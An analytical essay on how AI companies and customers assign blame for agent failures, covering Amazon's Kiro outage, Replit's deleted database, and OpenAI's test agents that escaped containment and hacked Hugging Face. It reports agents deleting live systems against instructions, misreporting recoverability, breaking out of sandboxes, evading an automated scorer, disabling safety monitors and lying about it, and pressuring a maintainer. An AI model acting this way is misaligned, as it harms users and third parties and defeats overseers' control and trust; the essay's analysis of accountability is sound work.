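Amazon released its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. Kiro turns a request into a detailed specification, then into code, documentation and tests, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon sells it by monthly subscription and also pressed its own employees to use it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. In November, Amazon told its engineers that it did not plan to support any more coding tools from other companies, according to a memo seen by Reuters. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) adds that Amazon wanted the engineers' feedback to improve its own. Amazon later relented and let them use OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude,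 according to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*.

In early December, AWS announced three new agents, including an autonomous version of Kiro. Amazon promised in *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build, secure, and operate* (2025) that they would work "for hours or days without constant intervention". AWS vice president Deepak Singh said that a customer could go to sleep and wake up to find a bunch of tasks done, according to GeekWire's *Amazon unveils frontier agents, new chips and private AI factories*. There is no evidence that the outage involved the new version of Kiro. But Amazon made these claims in the same month as the outage, when it would have been awkward to admit that a Kiro agent had taken down one of its own services.

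### The December outage

In mid-December, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed for 13 hours in one of the two regions AWS operates in mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times revealed that an AI coding tool, Kiro, was involved. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives a full summary of the report. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", the set-up the service ran on. Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require. Employees also described a second outage, involving a tool called Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee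 called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a rebuttal published on 20 February 2026, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error" (specifically misconfigured access controls), "not AI". It wrote that the same thing could have happened with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence" and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

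Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about less than the tone of Amazon's rebuttal suggests. Amazon called the interruption "brief" without giving its length, and it did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but an update to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that a spokesperson then said this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. According to Futurism, Amazon had also said, "In both instances, this was user error, not AI error." Amazon therefore does not dispute that the second failure occurred, although it disputes where.

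The word "user" is accurate but incomplete, because the engineer using Kiro was also on Amazon's staff and working under Amazon's rules. Amazon hasn't said publicly who misconfigured the access role. If someone else did, the engineer's only mistake may have been trusting the access they were given, and calling it "user error" would make them a moral crumple zone.

Amazon then trained its staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which are the ones customers rely on. According to The Decoder, these changes don't fit well with the claim of user error. I don't think they are strong evidence either way, because a second reviewer could catch a bad command from a person or an agent.

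Some accounts overstate the case against Kiro. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, an entry with an AI-written summary, attributes the outage to a malfunction and calls the changes unauthorised. The Financial Times's sources said engineers had allowed the changes.

### Whether Kiro asks before it acts

Amazon also said that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". Kiro's documentation allows a partial check of this claim, although the relevant pages date from May to August 2026 and the settings may have changed since the outage. Kiro's desktop version runs in Autopilot mode by default. In this mode, the agent can edit files and make architectural decisions without asking for approval at each step, according to Kiro's *Autopilot*. Kiro's *Privacy and security* says that a person must approve every shell command (a typed instruction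 to the computer) unless it is on the user's list of trusted commands. A user can trust every command by adding a single asterisk to that list.

"Any action" was therefore too broad, at least by 2026. The exception for file edits probably doesn't matter here, because deleting a cloud environment normally takes a command. So, as at PocketOS, either a person allowed the deletion or the control failed. If a person allowed it, Amazon would be right that someone made a mistake. But approval does little good if people approve without reading. An unnamed Amazon engineer told Fortune that people rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether" (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*).

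The documentation also makes it harder to accept that AI was involved only by coincidence. In Kiro's *Security considerations*, Amazon warns that the agent may interpret requests in unexpected ways and delete resources in production. For example, a request to "optimize" a customer's rented servers might shut them down. Amazon adds, "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro." The warning is sensible, but a tool that only runs the commands people type does not pose this danger.

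### Whether a person would have made the same error

Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the outage is almost certainly true. An engineer whose role allows them to delete an environment can do it by hand. An AWS employee made a comparable mistake in February 2017, when a mistyped command removed far more servers than intended and disrupted AWS's storage service in Northern Virginia for about four hours.

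But just because a person could have made the error doesn't mean that one would have. The 2017 employee slipped while trying to do something small, whereas Kiro, if the Financial Times's sources are right, carried out the action it had selected. An engineer asked to change a working service would rarely delete its whole environment first, though this does happen when an environment is easy to rebuild. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, said in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) that people have some knowledge of what they should not do, while an AI uses whatever resources it can reach to achieve its goal.

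The difference can be put as a ratio. Suppose that, with the same permissions and the same tasks, an agent causes outages *r* times as often as an engineer does. If *r* is at least 1, the share of the agent's outages that could have been avoided by using an engineer is

avoidable share = 1 − 1/*r*

If *r* is 1, the share of avoidable outages is zero and Amazon's word "coincidence" is fair. The share is 50% if *r* is 2 and 80% if *r* is 5. Whatever *r* is, none of the outages would have happened without the misconfigured role, so evidence that the role was a cause can't rule out the agent as another cause.

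Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which amounts to saying that *r* is about 1 or lower. It published no figures. The lack of evidence could also result from how Amazon classifies incidents. If it classifies every outage like the one in December as user error, it will count few AI errors however often its agents cause outages.

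Figures from elsewhere don't settle the question. Nolan cites a report by CodeRabbit, which sells code review, that examined 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. But the flaws a reviewer can find before release are a different problem from the deletion of a live system. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Tech Brew that AI code should be judged against the human error rate. By that standard, we can learn very little from one outage, since people cause outages too.

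### What Amazon's internal report could settle

Amazon wrote an internal report on the December outage but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The outage was small, so that isn't suspicious in itself. AWS did publish an explanation of the 2017 failure. It also blamed its own automation software for a much larger outage in October 2025, which Engadget says lasted 15 hours and resulted from a bug. So Amazon does not always blame people, though it wasn't selling the automation software to customers as a coding agent.

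The internal report could show what the engineer asked Kiro to do, whether Kiro displayed the deletion for approval, who approved it, and who had assigned the role. Most usefully, it could show whether an engineer making the same change by hand would have needed a second person's approval. The Financial Times's account suggests so. If that is right, Amazon's safeguard for manual changes didn't apply to changes made through an agent, and the use of AI was part of the control failure.

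A single report could not establish *r*, because that would require comparing many changes made by agents with many made by engineers. The report would also be Amazon's own account. But Amazon wrote it before the press took an interest, for engineers who needed to prevent another outage, so it is probably more candid than the February rebuttal.

On the public evidence, Amazon is right that access controls failed, but its claim that the cause was "not AI" is too strong. The Financial Times's sources were anonymous and may have been inclined to blame Kiro, since some Amazon employees were reluctant to use AI tools. But Amazon's detailed rebuttal did not address the sources' central claim about the deletion.

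### The March retail outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. On 2 March, shoppers saw incorrect delivery times, and Amazon reportedly lost about 120,000 orders. On 5 March, another failure locked shoppers out of checkout and account information for six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* puts the reported loss that day at 6.3 million orders.

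Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president responsible for Amazon's retail infrastructure, devoted part of a weekly meeting to the outages. A document prepared for the meeting originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw both versions, and Nolan reports that CNBC also saw the original wording. Treadwell acknowledged in a note that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. He announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical retail systems. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 of these systems would face stricter reviews and have to document more.

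Amazon again published a correction, stating that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that its cause "was unrelated to AI". Two paragraphs later, Amazon wrote that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

These statements are hard to reconcile. An engineer acted on bad advice from an AI tool. Amazon may have meant that the engineer would have made the same mistake by reading the wiki without the tool. That is possible, but the word "inferred" suggests that the wiki did not state the advice outright, and a person reading it might have noticed that it was out of date. Amazon could fairly blame the wiki, the engineer and the systems that let the error spread, in addition to the tool. But it denied any connection with AI, which went against its own evidence and served its interests, so this is a clearer case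 of biased attribution than the December outage.

Amazon's other denials do not contradict the deleted phrase. The phrase referred to a pattern over several months, whereas Amazon's correction covered incidents from one week. Amazon also denied that any of those incidents involved "AI-written code", a narrower category than AI-assisted changes. For example, a change that an engineer types by hand on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted but not AI-written.

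The deletion does not prove that anyone was hiding something. Whoever edited the document may have found the evidence for the pattern weak, and the Financial Times corrected parts of its first report. Amazon's reviews of the incidents since the third quarter would show whether the original wording was right.

Amazon told Fortune (2026) that reports of it requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get senior approval for AI-assisted changes were also wrong. This denial is compatible with the 90-day reset because, under the reported rules, the extra checks depended on which system an engineer was changing, so they could apply whether or not anyone had used AI.

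### xAI and an unauthorised change

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, without authorisation. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies.

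The technical part of this explanation is plausible because Grok raised one subject in many unrelated conversations, and the behaviour started and stopped abruptly. A changed instruction would produce this pattern, while a flaw from training would be unlikely to vanish within a day.

Outsiders can't check whether the change was really unauthorised, because xAI didn't identify who made it or who had authority over the prompt. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI for an instruction that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. If one person can change a public chatbot's instructions without review, and it happens again three months later, the company's controls are at fault as well. xAI partly conceded this in May, when it admitted that someone had circumvented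 its review process, promised tighter checks and began publishing Grok's prompts. Outsiders can compare the published prompts with xAI's later explanations, though they still have to trust that the published version is the one in use.

### Anthropic and a packaging mistake

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released much of the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. The company had published an update containing a file from which anyone could reconstruct the original code. Anthropic called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said the release had exposed no customer data or credentials.

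The file was in the published package, so the packaging explanation is well supported. But no one could tell from the package whether a person or an AI tool had prepared the faulty release. People had reason to ask, because Anthropic had promoted its own heavy use of AI for programming. Nolan reports that the company had told Fortune that AI generated 70% to 90% of its code, and that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had said he hadn't written a line of code in months.

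Cherny said the team had made a mistake in a manual step of the release process. He declined to blame an individual and said the company should have automated the step better. His explanation places responsibility on the organisation, which "human error" alone does not. It also suits a company that sells automation, because the remedy is more automation. Only the release logs could confirm that no AI tool contributed to the mistake. If none did, "human error" was correct, and this was not an AI failure, although it happened at an AI company.

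### Replit accepts fault

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a coding agent that non-programmers can use. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then incorrectly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", rather than blaming Lemkin for letting an agent work on a live database. He offered a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing their code.

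Masad's statement goes against the prediction that sellers will blame users, and it fits the available evidence. Lemkin's instructions were explicit, and a safer design was feasible, as Replit showed by introducing one. Replit may still have had a commercial reason to be candid. Lemkin had been posting screenshots to a large audience throughout the project, so the company would probably have been contradicted if it had blamed him. Masad could also present the new safeguards as product improvements. A less prominent customer without screenshots might have received a different answer, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

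### Sellers and buyers

Theory predicts that sellers will blame people and buyers will blame the tool. Three of the four sellers discussed here (Amazon, xAI and Anthropic) blamed people, while Replit blamed its own product. Two of the three buyers, Jer Crane of PocketOS and Lemkin, blamed the tools or the companies behind them. The third, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, blamed himself.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. A set-up mistake on his new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which parts were real. He recovered the data with help from AWS and later wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it make the changes from start to finish. Anthropic had not responded to Nolan when the article appeared, so there is no company account to compare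 with Grigorev's.

The seven cases lean the way theory predicts, but they're far too few to confirm it. Four of the seven speakers blamed people, and three of those four were sellers. If being a seller or a buyer made no difference, sellers would make up at least three of the four about 37% of the time.

The cases also differ. Amazon, xAI and Anthropic were explaining failures in their own operations, so the only people they could blame were their staff. Of the four sellers, only Replit was responding to a customer who had lost data, and its account largely agreed with the customer's. Crane and Grigorev both lost databases, but Grigorev could identify a set-up mistake he had made, so their different explanations may reflect different facts.

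Publicity distorts the sample further, because reporters are more likely to cover disputed explanations. Suppose sellers blame people after 300 of 1,000 failures. If reporters cover 10% of those cases and 2% of the other 700, the public will hear about 30 cases in which a seller blamed people and 14 in which it did not. Sellers would then appear to blame people 68% of the time instead of 30%. Coverage could also understate the rate if most customers quietly accept that a failure was their own fault.

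To measure the rate, researchers would need a record of every failure of a particular tool over a fixed period, including those that the seller and customer settled through technical support. They would then compare the seller's explanation of each failure with the logs and, where possible, with the customer's account. Replit, Anthropic and Amazon presumably have much of this information.

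## Company statements that blame the model

Amazon said the failures involving its coding tools were "not AI". Five months later, OpenAI attributed a much worse failure mainly to its own models.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Agents running on those models got out of the test and, over several days, broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI did not realise that the agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later.

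### OpenAI's wording from July to September

OpenAI gave its first account on 21 July, the day after it traced the break-in to its agents. OpenAI (2026) wrote that several models had driven the incident, "all with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", meaning that it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. It had also intentionally left off the safeguards that protect its public products, to measure what the models could do without them. It wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on the test and had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". OpenAI disclosed its own decision at once, but presented it as ordinary testing practice and the models' single-mindedness as the cause.

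Many reporters used the word "rogue", which does not appear in the statement. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, attributes the claim to OpenAI but quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying only, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), another entry with an AI-written summary, attributes the attack to a "malfunction". On 24 July, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the incident "marks an important moment for AI safety". The company's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions about it the day before.

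OpenAI then revised its account several times. In July it had called the most capable model involved "pre-release". A week later it said the model was an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release. If so, customers will never use the model that did most of the damage, and blaming it would hurt OpenAI's sales less than blaming Kiro would have hurt Amazon's. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part, and its agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

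OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, admitted more. It called the incident a "warning shot" and said that agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", which frames the agents as rogue even if the word is not used. But it also conceded that OpenAI had not extended its strongest safeguards to all internal tests, that an internal team had seen agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in late May, and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report published the same day, as quoted in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), contains nearly the same sentence, but with "could have" instead of "should have". The difference may be loose drafting, but the post's wording would be much more useful to a plaintiff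 alleging negligence, because it concedes that OpenAI fell short and not only that an earlier response was possible.

In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue", but now attributed the break-in to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". A misaligned model is one that pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers did not intend. The new explanation attributes the incident less to OpenAI's network and more to its model. This does not clear OpenAI of responsibility, since it trained the model, and its August post describes how training had rewarded some of the cheating.

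### The case for careless testing

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks OpenAI's account excuses the company. In his first post on the incident, Newport wrote that a system in this kind of test is built to get around restrictions and break into servers, and that "the real issue here was OpenAI's sloppiness". He cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had trained its models more aggressively to catch up with Anthropic and had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident". Some OpenAI staff were reportedly "unsurprised" when one happened.

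Newport returned to the subject in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, after Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents. He compares such agents to a dog with a weedwhacker strapped to it. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged the neighbours' cars, people would ask who had strapped the weedwhacker to it, not say that the dog had gone rogue. Newport calls letting agents hack for days without supervision "spectacularly negligent" and says AI companies tell the rogue story because it is "good business to keep us scared instead of angry".

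Other critics also suspected a sales pitch. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the July statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The statement gives him some support. It advertised the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart from the UK government's tests of such capabilities, and invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told PBS in *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that the rogue story was a distraction from the real problem.

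By September, the argument had reached the conservative site Townhall, where *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (Bolt, 2026) publicised a report that attributed the incident to human error. A report on "AI model hazards" from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy makes that case in detail. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. (This is not the Nguyen who led the mock juror experiment.) They describe the incident as a conventional failure of operational and technical safeguards, and they count 64 days between the first sighting in May and the day OpenAI found the last copy of the model still running. They argue that an investigator who starts with the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions risks building the company's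 defence for it.

Their strongest evidence is that OpenAI had several chances to stop. On 27 June, after an alert, its staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, another alert showed that agents had taken control of an internal system, and two days later OpenAI resumed the tests. Their broader claim, that a model's outputs are simply the result of human decisions, is weaker support for the argument. Human decisions also contribute to unforeseeable accidents, so the claim can't be used to tell a careless company from an unlucky one.

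### The case against "it didn't go rogue"

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the opposite error in his reply to Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University. Buckley had told Live Science that people had designed the test, relaxed its controls and underestimated the models. He was wary of the word "rogue" because the models had not developed an agenda of their own.

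Häggström, in *Going rogue*, accepts nearly all of Buckley's facts but finds his conclusion deeply misleading, because people who hear that a model did not go rogue will infer that they needn't worry. He gives the example of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys everything else to make more. It never abandons the goal people gave it, so by Buckley's standard it hasn't gone rogue either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* agrees that attempts to play down the model's part miss the point.

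Häggström also rejects the theory that OpenAI staged the incident for publicity, which some Swedish academics had taken seriously. Nothing in OpenAI's August account or the outside investigation supports it. Hutchins's complaint does not depend on the incident being staged, because a company can also get publicity out of a real accident.

The agents' recorded reasoning partly supports Häggström. One agent noted that its task covered the test's target and "not external HF", meaning Hugging Face, but went ahead when another agent told it to. Others read the same message board and declined to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". Newport thinks language models produce plausible plans without a reliable sense of what people would accept. That fits the first agent well enough, but it doesn't explain why other agents refused. OpenAI chose which passages to publish, so they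 can't show how common refusal was.

OpenAI's later experiments support both sides. When it ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. So the models were willing to do this, and OpenAI already had controls that would have made it much rarer. The choice of tasks mattered as well. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

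(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI had not used its monitors of agents' reasoning on this test. It wrote in August that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, it had by then improved the system to catch this kind of behaviour, using what it learned from its investigation, so the July version might have missed the signs. Monitoring the test would have prevented the break-in only if the July version had raised an alert and the team had acted on it, and an alert in June had not been enough to make OpenAI stop.

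Newport's explanation better shows who could have prevented the break-in, but it is little help in predicting what the models will do under weak controls elsewhere, which is what worries Häggström. OpenAI's phrase "warning shot" covers both questions but emphasizes Häggström's, which suits the company. A warning shot is the first sign of danger, but OpenAI had been receiving signs since May. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company had missed some of them and failed to act on others.

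### Who set the scope of the outside investigation

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident and limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity and reasoning, and let them talk to staff. They published a 91-page report on the same day as OpenAI's.

METR and Redwood's explanation of the Hugging Face attack differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote in July that the agents had broken in to get the test's answers. METR and Redwood found that, within hours of finding one another on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could keep it from detecting their method. In its August post, OpenAI accepted part of this explanation but still listed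 looking for solutions as a main reason for the attack.

The limits on dates excluded most of the decisions that critics blame, as the reconstruction by Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues makes clear:

| Date | Event | Within the period studied? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents breaking the test's restrictions | No |
| 27 June | Staff advise that a test can continue after an alert | No |
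| 5 July | An alert reveals that agents control an internal system | No |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | Yes |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirms that its models were involved | No |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds a last copy of the model still running | No |

METR acknowledged that its report did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised other systems, or whether OpenAI had investigated itself properly. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's understanding of events, but it did so as OpenAI's adviser.

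The public therefore knows very little about the managers' reasoning, though it knows a good deal about the agents'. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance. That may be true, since information often fails to reach the people who need it in large organisations, but no outsider has published a test of the claim. According to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, OpenAI has fired three researchers who raised alarms about its internal processes. If so, those researchers may be able to supply some of the missing information.

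OpenAI hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents either, and Forlini got no reply when she asked about it. The prompt would show whether OpenAI had told the agents to stay within the test. Without it, nobody outside the company can say exactly which instructions the agents broke.

### Ferguson's argument about tools

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks talk of disobedient agents is mostly an excuse. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he described human-like language about AI as an attempt to shield companies from liability for harm they had caused. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for an association of privacy professionals, quotes his argument that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. As noted earlier, he also said that audit trails show supposedly uncontrolled systems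 doing as they were told.

Ferguson isn't a habitual critic of the industry. In 2024, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, and the agency later cancelled that order under his leadership. In September 2026 he still opposed new laws. But by the end of that month the FTC had reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, one of OpenAI's outside investigators.

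Some scientists share his concern about language. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that phrases such as "going rogue" make AI harder to control.

However, Ferguson's claim does not accurately describe what happened in several cases. The coding agents that deleted PocketOS's and Jason Lemkin's databases broke rules they had been given. OpenAI did ask for hacking in its test, but at least one agent recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task. An audit trail from any of these incidents would show that the system departed from its instructions.

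Ferguson's argument would be stronger without the claim that the tools always obey, because his legal conclusion doesn't depend on it. A company that gives an agent broad access, knowing that agents sometimes ignore instructions, can be at fault when one does.

The shield he describes also protects companies more in some areas of law than in others. In a Senate hearing that week, the law professor Paul Ohm agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators but warned that hacking laws are poorly suited to them. The main federal statute applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. A company that can truthfully blame "actions that no human directed" has a nearly complete defense to that charge. It has a much weaker defense to a claim of unfair business practices or negligence, which depends on what the company should have done to prevent the harm.

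### California's lawsuit

California brought that kind of claim on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). California's AB 316 bars OpenAI from arguing in its defence that its models acted alone, so much will depend on what the company could have foreseen.

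OpenAI can fairly point out that it tested the environment before using it, and that the agents got out through software flaws nobody had previously reported. It has called the incident "unprecedented" from the start. That seemed accurate in July, because Anthropic had not yet disclosed that its own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, in one case as early as April.

A defendant usually has to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact way it occurs. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and asked powerful models to hack, so the obvious danger was that they would hack something else. The sightings in May and the decision to carry on in June make it harder to argue that this danger was unforeseeable, and harder still if the Financial Times is right about the warnings. These remain allegations. A court could find that OpenAI responded reasonably to what it knew at the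 time, and the state has an interest in presenting every early signal as clearer than it was. However, the state can demand the documents from May and June, which METR cannot.

### Later disclosures

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public learned of them months later.

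In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". On 28 July, OpenAI had promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. If it discovered the Medicare breach only in September, it had a detection problem, but if it already knew in July, it broke its promise, and no explanation of the agent's motives would excuse that. The date on which OpenAI's staff first identified the breach would show which happened.

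On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. "Benign" understates the seriousness of disabling a monitor, but the admission is unusual because a company protecting itself would normally offer some cause.

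In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic could have blamed the institute for setting up a dangerous test, but in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

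The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) supports putting much of the blame on the model. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, so it can't simply have mistaken the target for part of an exercise. Anthropic used the word "dishonesty" about its own product, and the word made that product look worse. Ferguson would presumably still dislike it, because it describes software as if it were a person.

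### Whether blaming the model pays

Critics assume that the rogue framing earns AI companies money, but none of these critics offers evidence that customers bought more or investors paid more because of it. The July statement did promote OpenAI's products, and reporters spread the story of a frighteningly capable model. Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer of the software company Box, observed that both companies came out of it looking great.

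The downsides for OpenAI are easier to see. It paused training of Astra, its next model, for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It moved staff and computing power to safety work. It also faces the California lawsuit and inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the FTC and several state attorneys general.

Most of this would have followed from the break-in whatever OpenAI had said about it. To judge the effect of the framing, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had said only that its staff ran a test carelessly. It would then have admitted negligence sooner, which would have helped plaintiffs, but it could also have fixed the test and resumed training. By attributing the break-in to misaligned models, OpenAI gave itself a bigger problem, because other models might share the fault. Altman acknowledged this when he told the journalist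 Alex Heath, whom Mowshowitz quotes, that training had slowed because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Regulators can also infer that models already on sale might have the same fault. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher who believes that OpenAI was shifting blame to its model, thinks such talk has also helped turn the public against AI companies.

On this evidence, the framing probably did OpenAI more harm than good. It brought a burst of attention in July and perhaps some protection from hacking charges, but the delays to training continued for months. A laboratory with a smaller accident and no investigators might gain more than it lost from the same framing.

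The timing gives the critics some support. OpenAI's statement was most promotional in July, when outsiders had no transcripts, and most candid in August, on the day METR and Redwood published theirs. This pattern fits a company that gives less self-serving accounts when others can check them. OpenAI also learned a great deal in those five weeks, so an honest company's account would have become fuller too. But the people who wrote the July statement would already have known about the agents OpenAI's own team had seen in May, unless nobody had told them.

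## Reporting rules that could correct biased accounts

OpenAI greatly expanded its account of the Hugging Face break-in on the day outside researchers published theirs. Reporting laws could put other companies under similar pressure by making them describe failures to someone who can check what they say. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law on reporting AI incidents since 2024. All three laws set deadlines, but they require little information about causes and keep the reports themselves out of public view.

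### Europe's Article 73

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or calculates credit scores. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

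*Article 73*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires the provider to tell a national authority as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for infrastructure failures or widespread infringements. It can send an incomplete report first. It then does its own investigation, and must warn the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

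The company therefore makes the first judgment about causation, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would make it easier for the company to judge in its own favor. The draft starts with a broad but-for test that includes indirect harm, such as a doctor's wrong diagnosis after an AI system misread a scan. But it then excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. A provider that blames the user could conclude that it has nothing to report, and the authority would never see the evidence for that conclusion. The exclusion doesn't cover misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen, but the provider is also the first to decide what was foreseeable. The final guidance was due in August 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers events up to May 2026, lists it as still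 unpublished.

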